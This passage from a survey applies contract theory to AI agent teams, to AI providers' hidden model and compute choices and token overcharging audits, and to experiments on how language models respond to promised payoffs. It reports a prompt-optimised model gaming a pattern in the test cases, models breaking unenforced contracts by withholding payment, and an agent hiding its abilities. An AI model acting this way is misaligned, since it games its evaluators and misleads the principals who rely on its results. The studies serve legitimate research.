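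With complements, finding a good contract is easy for one agent but hard for a team. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff for supermodular rewards. Removing an agent from such a team lowers the others' contributions and so raises the pay needed to motivate them, which rules out starting with a large team and trimming it.

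Feldman and colleagues found a similar reversal for ultra rewards. With a team, no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful fraction of the best payoff. Even gross substitutes rewards no longer have a fast exact algorithm, unless P = NP. If the firm assigns agents to roles and counts the value of the best matching, removing one agent can set off a chain of reassignments, so each agent's marginal contribution, and therefore its pay, depends on the whole team. This makes it NP-hard to get arbitrarily close to the best payoff.

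### When each agent has several actions

In *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, each agent can take any subset of its own actions. One agent may then do less because another does less, even when their work overlaps. The paper's example could describe a bug that affects a server and its client. One agent can write a quick patch for the server at a cost of 0.1 or rewrite the module at a cost of 0.24. Another can update the client at almost no cost.

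| First agent's choice | Chance of success without the client update | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 |
| Quick patch | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| Rewrite | 0.75 | 1 |

If the second agent updates the client, the first is willing to rewrite the module for a share of 0.32, and the firm keeps almost 0.68. If the firm stops paying for the update, the first agent switches to the quick patch, and the chance of success falls from 1 to 0.4375. Getting the rewrite without the client update would take a share of 0.448. (The first agent can also do both of its own steps, but it never wants to at these shares.)

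Every contract still has at least one equilibrium. To see why, consider

φ(S) = f(S) − Σ c(Sᵢ)/αᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the set of actions that agent i takes. Whenever one agent switches to a choice it prefers, φ rises. It cannot rise forever, because there are finitely many combinations of actions, so the switching must end in an equilibrium. A single demand query that prices each action at its cost divided by its owner's share finds one.

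But the firm may not get this equilibrium. In another of the paper's examples, ten agents can each take one action, at a cost of 0.005. The job succeeds with probability 0.2 if one or two agents work, and each further agent adds 0.1. The best contract pays every agent a share of 0.05, all ten work, and the firm keeps 0.5. If only one agent works, however, a second would add nothing, so the other nine have no reason to start. Every contract for this job has an equilibrium in which at most one agent works, and the firm then keeps at most 0.2.

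This reward is XOS. If the reward is submodular instead, the firm can protect itself by paying more. Suppose that under some contract no agent wants to drop any of its actions, though some might want to add or exchange actions. If the firm pays slightly more than double, every equilibrium of the new contract has at least half the original chance of success. The higher pay gives agents more reason to take their original actions, so they leave them out only if other actions have replaced much of their value. The paper uses this *doubling lemma* to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff in every equilibrium, not just the most favourable one.

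The firm might also coordinate the agents by sending each a private recommendation, drawn at random from a plan they all know. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) studies the resulting equilibria and shows that, for submodular and XOS rewards, they raise the firm's best payoff by at most a constant factor.

The following table gives the best guarantees that fast algorithms can offer with value and demand queries.

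| Reward function | One agent, many actions | Many agents, one action each | Many agents, many actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact | Any chosen accuracy | Any chosen accuracy |
| Gross substitutes | Exact | A fixed fraction | A fixed fraction |
| Submodular | Any chosen accuracy | A fixed fraction | A fixed fraction |
| XOS | Any chosen accuracy | A fixed fraction | No fixed fraction |
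| Supermodular | Exact | No fixed fraction | No fixed fraction |

The negative result for XOS rewards comes from *Equal-Pay Contracts*, which attributes the difficulty to demand queries that don't account for which agent owns each action. Suppose success is worth 1 to the firm, and four actions each add 0.25 to the chance of success and cost about 0.125. Two of them belong to one agent and two to another. The firm can get both actions from one agent by promising that agent half the reward, which leaves the firm 0.25 in expectation. To get one action from each agent, it has to promise each of them about half the reward, which leaves it almost nothing.

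### Budgets and equal pay

A firm may have to cap the total share of the reward it pays to agents, for instance because investors own the rest. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) shows that when each agent has only one action and rewards are XOS, an algorithm can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result possible under the cap.

But *One Action Too Many*'s earlier impossibility result for budgets and submodular rewards requires only one agent to have one extra action. Feldman and colleagues give that agent a choice between a good action and a bad one, while the others either work or idle. Without the good action, the project almost certainly fails. The firm can afford to induce the good action only if a specific half of the other agents also work, and finding that half takes exponentially many queries.

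The construction depends on one agent doing less when others do less, as in the client and server example. With gross substitutes this cannot happen, and a fast algorithm can again guarantee a fixed fraction under any budget.

Another constraint requires the firm to give every agent it hires the same share. Suppose one agent contributes 0.5 and needs a share of 0.3, while five others each contribute 0.1 and need a share of 0.02. With unequal pay, the firm hires all six for a total share of 0.4 and keeps 0.6. With equal pay, hiring all six would mean giving each a share of 0.3, or 1.8 in total. The firm therefore hires only the five smaller contributors, who produce 0.5 for a total share of 0.1, and keeps 0.45.

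*Equal-Pay Contracts* shows that this loss grows slowly with the number of agents, n. With XOS rewards, the best unequal contract earns at most on the order of log n/log log n times as much as the best equal one. For a thousand agents, this ratio of logarithms is about 3.6. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, also found a roughly logarithmic loss and showed that relaxing the rule can reduce it to a constant factor.

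Requiring equal pay makes the best contract easy to find when rewards are additive. If each agent has one action, the firm can try each agent's required share as the common share. For each share, it considers only the agents willing to work for it and, for every team size, picks those who contribute most. Equal pay does not make the problem easier for more complicated rewards, because the best contracts in the known hard examples already pay agents equally.

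### Matching tasks to agents

When the firm has several projects, it also has to decide which agents work on each one. In the model in *Multi-Project Contracts* (2025), several agents can share a project, but each agent can join only one. Feldman reports that a fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff in this setting too, for submodular and XOS rewards.

All these models assume that the firm knows what each agent can do and at what cost. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, drop this assumption but allow only one agent per task, which removes free riding. Each agent reports its ability and cost, and may lie. The firm then assigns the task and sets the payment for success using a rule it announced in advance.

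With one task, an agent's incentives depend only on its cost divided by its probability of success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 0.45 and one that succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of 0.25 both need a payment of 0.5, and they rank all offers the same way. The first is worth more to the firm, so the rule for choosing between agents must also account for success probabilities. The best rule works much like an auction and is easy to compute. With N agents and K possible types of each, the firm earns at least 1/(NK) of what it could earn if it knew every agent's type.

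With several tasks, an agent may be relatively cheap at one and expensive at another, so a single ranking of agents no longer works. As with random inspections, there may be no best rule, because the firm can sometimes keep gaining by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them. For a fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues can still find a rule that comes as close as they like to the limit of what the firm can gain.

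### Orchestrators and copies of one model

An *orchestrator* is a program that splits a job into parts and assigns them to sub-agents. The team model fits best when different companies run the sub-agents, and each company pays its own computing bill and earns a share of the reward for one final result. The company behind a testing agent could then save on computing and still collect its share whenever the coding agent got the patch right. An orchestrator that tests each part separately can reduce this problem by paying for each part.

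Task matching fits an orchestrator's assignment problem better when each sub-agent works alone on a separate part of the project. An orchestrator serving several customers who benefit from the same project resembles the broker in *BROCADE* (2026), which collects payments from several principals to pay a team.

Often, however, one company runs all the sub-agents as copies of the same model. It pays all the computing bills and receives all the payments, so it gains nothing when one copy leaves the work to another. For the customer, the copies are therefore a single agent with many actions. If there are two patches and each costs 0.1, a customer that offers two copies 0.4 each pays the company 0.8 for work it would do for 0.4.

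Inside that company, the orchestrator needs no contracts to overcome free riding if the copies follow its instructions. It can find the team with the highest welfare, f(S) − c(S), using one demand query with each price set to the sub-agent's true cost. With additive rewards, it runs every sub-agent that contributes more than it costs. Finding the most profitable team of separately owned sub-agents is NP-hard even in this additive case.

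The orchestrator's main constraint may be computing power rather than pay. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) comes closer to this case by giving each agent a size and requiring the team to fit within a total capacity, although its agents still need incentives to work. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) use "contract" differently, to mean a formal specification that limits how many resources an AI agent may use and how long it may run. Such a limit can stop a sub-agent from using too many resources, but it doesn't give the sub-agent an incentive to put in enough effort.

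Copies of a model that share an owner can also have conflicting interests. If a developer trains each copy on a separate reward, one copy may gain from behaviour that lowers the total. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) let a principal choose which learning agents to recruit and what to offer them, then tested the contracts in simulated social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. Their search found contracts that improved coordination and raised the group's total reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models that share an owner and a set of weights free-ride in this way.

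## The AI company as the agent: hidden choices of model and compute

The company that runs an AI system pays for its computing and collects its fees, so it has costs and income in the sense that contract theory assumes. Its customer sees the answer, but not three choices that the company, or provider, made along the way:

- Which model answered. A smaller model costs less to run, and so does a *quantised* copy of the same model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. In the SWE-bench data from the experiment with adaptive contracts, GPT-5 cost almost eight times as much as GPT-5 mini.
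- How long the model reasoned. The energy a model uses grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it generates, as Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues found in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025).
- Which checks the provider ran. Running tests, looking up sources or having a second model review the work all take computing time, and a correct answer looks the same without them.

### What tokens and subscriptions reward

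Suppose an answer takes x tokens, and each token costs the provider c. If the customer pays r per token, the provider earns (r − c)x, so it gains from longer answers. If the customer pays a flat subscription fee F, the provider earns F − cx, so it gains from shorter ones. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen therefore expect wordiness under token pricing and lower quality under subscriptions. Under either scheme, the provider also gains by secretly using a cheaper model, which lowers c without changing r or F.

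In the combinatorial model, an agent on a flat fee does nothing. Real providers do more because subscribers can cancel, but they may still economise where subscribers are unlikely to notice. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point to a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and to setting the default effort level in the middle of the range. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read the drop as a sign that AI agents act like profit-maximisers. The evidence is thin, since the changes were also meant to make answers faster, and a provider that charges by the token loses revenue when its model thinks less.

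### What audits found

A provider that charges by the token can overcharge by reporting too many tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so "Damascus" may count as two tokens or four. Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider that had to disclose its model's token probabilities, and so could report only plausible splits. It could overcharge by up to 11.2% with one small Llama model, though by less than 2% when stricter settings left fewer splits plausible. Charging by the character removes the incentive to overreport. They proved that a price that adds up token by token can remove this incentive only if it depends on the characters alone.

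But a price per character still rewards long answers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 live services for padding. They sent each question twice, asking for a longer answer the second time. A normal service then writes much more, while one that already pads its answers adds little. Seven services behaved as if they were padding. In tests on open models, the method wrongly flagged honest services less than 2% of the time. But it can't reveal a provider's motive, and it also counts an undisclosed instruction to be thorough as padding.

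Customers cannot read much of what they pay for, because most large providers bill for every reasoning token but return only the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). *CoIn* (2025) notes that these hidden tokens often make up most of the cost. An outside auditor can check token counts if the provider shares the model's token probabilities. A test that uses them, from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), detected simulated overcharging within about 70 answers.

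Model substitution is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated it with open models. Text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a quantised copy from the original. A statistical comparison of outputs also did no better than chance when the provider substituted only a fifth of the answers. Some substitutions would do the customer little harm. On a test of general knowledge, a quantised Llama model scored 77.8% and the original scored 78.2%. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, but the provider has to choose to install it. Under heavy load, it reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%.

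*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one of two later audits of real services, examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that these models answer correctly and cheaper ones usually miss. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the ten that did not. A flag can have causes other than a substituted model, such as altered instructions. The test also misses many substitutions. It raised a flag in only 4% of simulations in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers in place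 of Astra. Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of them, account balances confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

Both audits used the AI companies' own services as the honest reference, so they are evidence about resellers and do not establish whether the companies themselves substitute models.

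### Paying for quality when costs are unknown

If customers can't verify the model, they can pay for the quality of its answers. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, worked out how much this costs. Suppose an answer either passes or fails a test. A large model passes with probability p and costs the provider b. A small model passes with probability p′ and costs nothing. As at any breakpoint, the lowest sufficient payment per pass is the extra cost divided by the extra success, b/(p − p′). This averages

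b / (1 − p′/p)

per answer. If the models pass 90% and 60% of the time, the customer pays 3b on average. If they pass 50% and 20% of the time, it pays only 1.67b, although the task is harder, because the test separates the models better.

If we treat a pass as evidence that the provider used the large model, the ratio p′/p is the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate. Saig and colleagues proved that the same formula holds for any number of models and quality scores when the customer knows only an upper bound b on the difference in cost. The cheapest contract that works for all such costs pays out according to the statistical test with the lowest worst-case ratio.

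The paper calculates contracts from benchmark results for three sizes of Llama model, with costs estimated from electricity use. The customer had to pay more on an easier programming benchmark than on a harder one, because the largest model had a smaller lead over the others. Not knowing the provider's costs raised the average payment by about 15%. For conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and a bonus for the best. When costs were unknown, that maximum rose from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens, an increase of about 8%, though the paper reports it as 1.7%.

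### Choosing a model and a token budget

The provider in those contracts chooses only a model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson also let it choose how many tokens to spend. With x tokens, a model answers a percentage

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

of questions correctly. M is the most it can achieve, and k determines how fast it gets there. Let c be the cost of a token, measured against the value to the customer of one percentage point of accuracy. A provider with a share α then maximises αq(x) − cx.

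An extra token is worth αMke^(−kx) to the provider, and the first token is worth αMk. The provider therefore spends nothing unless its share exceeds the *activation threshold*

τ = c/(Mk).

Above this threshold, it adds tokens until the next one is worth exactly its cost, which happens at x = (1/k) ln(α/τ). Substituting this into q(x) gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α), so the customer keeps

(1 − α) · M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

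The derivative with respect to α is M(τ/α² − 1), which is zero at α = √τ. With one model, this is the best share, and it gives the customer M(1 − √τ)². The payoff has a smooth peak, unlike the sawtooth in the combinatorial model, because the provider can adjust its effort by tiny amounts.

The jump returns when the provider can choose between two models. Its profit from a model is M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)], minus the cost of any *burn-in*, the tokens the model must use before its accuracy rises above zero. The provider uses whichever model is more profitable at a given α, and switches to the better model at the share θ where the two profits are equal. If the burn-in costs nothing and the better model also has the lower threshold τ, the provider uses only that model.

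Two Llama 3.2 models illustrate this on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The smaller model has 1 billion parameters, a ceiling of 50% and a token cost of 0.005; the larger has 3 billion, 82% and 0.02. Taken separately, their best shares are about 0.14 and 0.23, but the provider switches to the larger model only when its share reaches 0.367.

| Share offered | Model used | Accuracy | Customer keeps |
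|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43% | 37.2 |
| 0.23 | Smaller | 46% | 35.4 |
| 0.367 | Larger | 70% | 44.6 |

If a customer wanted the larger model and offered a share of 0.23, which would be best if that model were the only one available, the provider would use the smaller one. The customer should offer 0.367 instead. At that share, the provider uses the larger model and cuts its budget from about 700 tokens to about 590, so the customer gets better answers from fewer tokens.

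These shares depend heavily on the assumed costs. At 0.005 per token, a correct answer is worth only as much as 20,000 tokens from the smaller model. If it were worth 100 times more, the switching point would fall to a hundredth of its current value, about 0.004, while √τ for the larger model would fall only to a tenth, about 0.023. The customer would offer 0.023 to get enough reasoning, and because that is above the switching point, the provider would already be using the larger model. So a customer that pays for results has to worry about substitution mainly on tasks worth little compared with the computing they need.

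### How well the predictions held up

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to six small open models on 2,962 MATH questions and about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The fit was close, with R² of at least 0.98. To measure accuracy at a budget of x tokens, they counted the questions a model answered correctly within x tokens. The flattening of the curve therefore reflects how long the answers are, and doesn't prove that extra reasoning on the same question has diminishing returns.

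They then replaced the provider with a bandit algorithm that chose between two models and 21 token budgets. In each of 2,000 rounds it received a random share, answered 16 questions and observed its profit. It learned to switch models near the predicted share:

| Smaller and larger model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
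| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

The learned values are within about 16% of the predictions. The algorithm's inputs made learning somewhat easier because they included the logarithm of the share, which appears in the theoretical formula for profit. A simpler algorithm without this input showed similar trends but needed 5,000 rounds. A second bandit, playing the customer, tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained provider and settled near the predicted best share.

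Sreenivas and Larson chose the larger model's cost in most pairs to make a switch occur, so the table does not show what real providers would do at market prices. In one of the exceptions, a DeepSeek model could reach 75% on MATH and the smallest Llama only 50%, but DeepSeek needed almost 1,000 tokens before it got anything right. The provider used Llama at every share of the reward. Llama was also the efficient choice at those costs, because a provider that keeps the whole reward maximises welfare, and the provider chose Llama even then.

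Three larger language models faced the same decisions with a log of past rounds. They shifted towards the better model as the share rose, but set their token budgets too low. Even with only two models to choose from, a provider may not find its best response.

### From a short menu to sets of steps

The bandit had 42 options and the statistical contracts involve only three models, which is few enough to compare without a clever method. If a provider with those 42 options also decides whether to take each of ten further steps, such as running the tests, searching the documentation or asking for a second opinion, it has 43,008 options. The combinatorial model is meant for jobs like this.

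Reasoning by a single model falls into one of the easy classes. If we divide the reasoning into blocks of 100 tokens, accuracy depends only on the number of blocks, so the reward is symmetric and therefore ultra. The reward is still ultra with a burn-in, when the first blocks are useless without later ones.

To apply the model to a whole system, somebody has to estimate f. The direct way is to run the system on a sample of tasks with some steps switched off, and record how often each combination succeeds. For two steps i and j, with a set S of other steps left on, the number to calculate is

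f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S).

The interaction between two steps is negative if they are substitutes and positive if they are complements. Since it combines four success rates, each with its own error, estimating it to within 0.05 can take about 1,500 runs per combination, or 6,000 in all. Ten steps have 45 pairs, and the result for each pair may change with S, the set of other steps chosen. Measuring the success rates of all 1,024 combinations to within 0.05 would take about 400,000 runs. A computer could then find the best share almost instantly, so at this scale collecting the data is much harder than doing the computation.

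AI researchers often publish *ablation studies*, which typically remove one component at a time from the full system. These can rule out some classes for f, but can't show which class it belongs to. If doing nothing never succeeds, the drops in success rate from removing each step add up to at most the full success rate when f is submodular, and at least that rate when f is supermodular. When a fix needs both a patch and a database migration, removing either lowers the success rate from 1 to 0. The drops add up to 2, so f cannot be submodular. In the earlier example with the logs and the tests, the drops add up to 0.4, less than the success rate of 0.5 for doing both, so f cannot be supermodular.

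Ablation can also make steps look more like substitutes than they are. An agent that is not allowed to run the tests might read its code more carefully instead, which hides part of what the tests contribute.

The indirect evidence on AI systems is mixed. The burn-in on MATH is a form of complementarity, and the flattening afterwards looks like substitution. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a budgeting method in which a language model predicts how the quality of each stage of a project grows with spending. One version adds the stages' qualities, and the other multiplies them, which treats the stages as complements. They also describe a theory of automation in which neighbouring AI steps are complements because a person has to check only the last one. Both are modelling assumptions, so neither shows how the steps of a real coding agent combine.

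A customer usually cannot switch off steps inside a provider's system, so it would need the provider or an outside evaluator to do the measuring. The provider has reasons to mislead. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that consistently chooses actions that hide its abilities. If the principal can't verify the costs of the agent's actions, the agent can also overstate them.

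### Who would offer an outcome-based price

A customer can pay for results without knowing f, but it may then offer a poor price. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that pay for performance should replace token prices and subscriptions, and some large providers already promote it. Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents suggests that an employer could pay one amount for each successful candidate an AI recruiter screens and another for each successful hire. The screening payment is easier to collect without doing useful work, since the employer learns only later whether the candidates were good.

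Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen do not expect outcome-based prices to spread automatically. If providers compete mainly on performance, they may keep charging for compute. If a few providers dominate, only customers with enough bargaining power will be able to negotiate outcome-based prices. These prices could also spread because customers like them.

Competition can discipline providers, but competition on the price per token can make overreporting worse. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider a new provider that undercuts an honest one and makes up the difference by overreporting tokens. If it charged half as much per token and reported twice as many tokens, it would earn as much per answer as the honest provider and attract more customers. A customer that compared spending per fixed bug would not be misled, but it would need the same measure of success that an outcome-based contract requires.

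Reputation works best when customers can notice a decline. On the SWE-bench bugs, GPT-5 leads GPT-5 mini by only about five percentage points. A customer that knew GPT-5's success rate would need about 670 comparable jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a switch to GPT-5 mini at the 5% significance level. A large software company could run that many within weeks, but a small one might never do so. Reputation also matters less to a seller that can disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of 17 unofficial resellers were run by individuals without transparent identities, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper appeared.

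The standard model also assumes that the customer writes the contract, but AI providers usually set their own prices. *Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) studies a provider that offers a menu of payments tied to the outcome, lets the user choose one, and then takes a hidden action. The paper aims to compute menus that let the user trust the provider even though its action is hidden.

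In the example of the bug with three possible causes, the customer's own best offer was half the value of a fixed bug. If the provider sets the price instead and has no rivals, it charges almost the full value, takes all three steps and keeps nearly all of the 0.40 in welfare. If a rival's offer would leave the customer with 0.20, the provider has to lower its price to 4/5 of the value, but it still fixes every bug. If competition pushes the price down to 1/2 of the value, the provider stops rewriting the module and half the bugs remain, but the customer is still better off, with 0.25.

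## The AI model as the agent: responses to payment and reward

Unlike the company that runs it, an AI model has no income or computing bill, so it is not obvious what would count as paying it. A payment could be points promised in a prompt, the reward a developer uses in training, or something the model could keep, such as money or a computing budget.

| Payment | What stands for cost | When to expect a best response |
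|---|---|---|
| Points in a prompt | Points the prompt deducts for each step | If the model treats the score as its goal and can do the arithmetic |
| Reward in training | A penalty for length or computing, if the developer sets one | If training covers similar tasks and tries the better options often enough |
| Money, computing credits or permissions | What the model gives up from its own budget | If the model has lasting goals that these goods serve |

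### Paying for information that helps someone else

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested promised points with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two AI models each have to choose one of four options with known values. One option in each set is unsafe, and a model can learn which only from its partner. The game goes as follows:

1. Each model either answers an easy question for 0.35 points, or gives up those points and pays a query cost k to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe.
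2. A model that paid can post a warning.
3. Each model chooses an option. The team succeeds if both choose their most valuable safe option.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. If the tested model pays for the query, the team always succeeds, and if it answers the easy question, the team always fails. Success is worth 1 point in total, of which the model gets a share α. It therefore earns α − k from the query and 0.35 from the easy question, and the two are equal at

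α = 0.35 + k.

This is the same kind of breakpoint as in the combinatorial model, for a job with one action. The query raises the chance of success from 0 to 1 and costs 0.35 + k, including the points the model gives up. Malenfant tried nine values of k from 0 to 0.40, so the total cost is never more than 0.75 and the query is always worthwhile for the team as a whole.

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model paid for the query.

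| Model | Query loses 0.05 | Break-even | Query gains 0.05 | All cases where the query loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |

The first three models switch close to the predicted boundary. Malenfant estimated the share at which each model pays half the time, with mean errors of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. These errors mostly reflect how the models handle ties. The tested shares near the boundary were 0.05 apart and Malenfant interpolated between them, so a model that followed the theory perfectly and always paid at break-even would show an error of 0.025.

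The combinatorial model assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. Nemotron almost never does, so a principal would have to offer it slightly more than the breakpoint.

The test is also easy, because the prompt shows the payoff from each choice and the model only has to compare two numbers. Finding the best of many sets of steps is much harder.

### Models that pay at a loss

Fable, Muse and Opus often paid for the query when doing so lowered their own score, although they answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Malenfant asked for a one-line reason with each decision. In a typical case, Fable noted that it would lose 0.05 points by paying for the query and refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". A stated reason may not be the real cause of a choice, but this one fits the behaviour, since giving Fable the whole prize instead of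 none raised its rate of paying by only 4.7 percentage points.

A principal that relied on the theory would overpay such a model. At a query cost of 0.10, the principal would offer a share of 0.45 for work that Fable nearly always does without payment.

Opus's behavior is a bigger problem for the theory. It paid for the query in about 15% of cases when doing so would lose it 0.05, but in 59% of cases when the loss was larger. Raising its share from far below the boundary to just below it would therefore make the team less likely to succeed, which can never happen with an agent that always chooses its best response.

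The models also behaved differently when the partner was another AI model. At a query cost of 0.10, each model earns 0.55 if both pay and 0.35 if neither does. A model that pays alone loses 0.10, and one that answers the easy question while its partner pays earns 0.50. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is at least 90% likely to pay too.

In this setting, Sol paid every time and its teams always succeeded, while Fable paid 27% of the time and its teams never succeeded. At query costs between 0.20 and 0.30, Sol still paid in at least 70% of cases, although a self-interested model would have left the work to its partner. So Sol looked selfish with a scripted partner but cooperative with a real one, and Fable showed nearly the opposite pattern. A principal could not predict either model's behaviour in one version of the game from its behaviour in the other.

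Many smaller models performed too poorly for incentives to matter. Eight of the 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, never achieved team success, in some cases because they rarely gave answers in a valid format.

### Prompts that skip the work

Malenfant then used an optimiser that rewrites a model's prompts to raise its score in the game. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of paying for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. In these games the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts told Muse to choose the second most valuable.

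Muse's success rate with the new prompts fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. With its original prompts, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in these two versions, respectively.

A principal that pays for results has no reason to object to the shortcut while the shortcut works, since the principal gets the same success without the cost of the queries. The danger is that the principal sees a perfect record without knowing that it depends on a pattern in the test cases.

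Malenfant's remedy is a second optimiser, CREDIT, which generates sets of games that look identical to the model but have different unsafe options. A query earns credit only if it improves the result, after costs, in every game in the set. With the prompts that CREDIT produced, Muse and Opus paid for the query every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. But they also paid when they didn't need to. In the version where the least valuable option was unsafe, only 7% of Muse's queries improved the result enough to cover their cost.

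### Contracts that nobody enforces

A model may also have to choose a contract or keep to one. Malenfant summarises a 2025 experiment by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals chose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and the agents chose how much costly effort to put in. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium.

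*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that nothing enforces. A customer and a caterer agree on terms in ordinary language, then alternate payments and deliveries over 11 weeks. To test whether models keep to a contract, Sajja and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 contracts written in advance. The other party was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

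The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Sol did so in 90% of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after it had received all the food. It ended with an average of 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract. Opus broke the contract first in 42% of its games as the caterer. In one, it stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to keep.

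The customer, which is the principal in contract theory, withheld the last payment. That is a best response if nothing happens afterwards, but the combinatorial model assumes that the principal always pays what it promised. A firm that lets an AI model handle payments to other agents may therefore need some way to enforce them.

However, these models did not consistently serve their own interests. When they negotiated the terms themselves, about 15% of their agreements left at least one party worse off than it would have been with no deal.

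All these results came from prompts that told the models to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the other party again, the models broke contracts far less often, at rates from 2.8% to 13.1%, and usually earned less. For these models, the promised points seem to work more like one instruction among several, which another instruction can override, whereas a human contractor still wants the money after a client asks for honesty.

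### Things a model could keep

Promised points might have more effect if they bought the model something. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes three conditions for a real incentive:

- The principal can set it, and the agent can see it before acting.
- It depends on verified results.
- It changes what the agent can do or receive.

Su measures the response with an *incentive elasticity*, the percentage change in the value delivered per unit of cost when an incentive changes by 1% and everything else stays fixed. Two further measures are how quickly an incentive's effect fades and what fraction of an agent's claimed successes are false.

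In an experiment with 60 office tasks, Su told a model that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The model completed 52 tasks with this message and 54 without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). This is only weak evidence that such promises do nothing, because three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the model had almost no room to improve. A promise could have helped on only about 15 tasks.

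Su also sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more time to think, and allowed a second attempt at any task. All 60 tasks then succeeded, at nearly five times the cost. But a stronger model with a second attempt does better whether or not it responds to incentives. Su's elasticity has the same weakness, because an agent with more permissions can accomplish more even if it is indifferent to having them. To measure the effect of an incentive, the principal would have to promise resources for later while keeping those for the current task fixed.

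Su concedes that "we cannot pay a language model" and proposes computing credits, wider permissions and continued operation instead. An agent that expects to keep its position has a reason to work hard even when slacking would earn it more on the current task. If working hard earns it u per task and slacking earns it v, Su calculates that it will work hard if it values the next task's payoff at least 1 − u/v times as much as the current one's. With u = 0.08 and v = 0.10, this threshold is 0.2.

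The formula assumes that the principal always catches slacking and never punishes hard work. But in Su's model, the principal ends the bonuses after any verified failure, and a hard-working agent also fails sometimes. If hard work succeeds 90% of the time and slacking 50%, and the principal checks every result, the threshold in this example is 0.4, twice the value from the formula.

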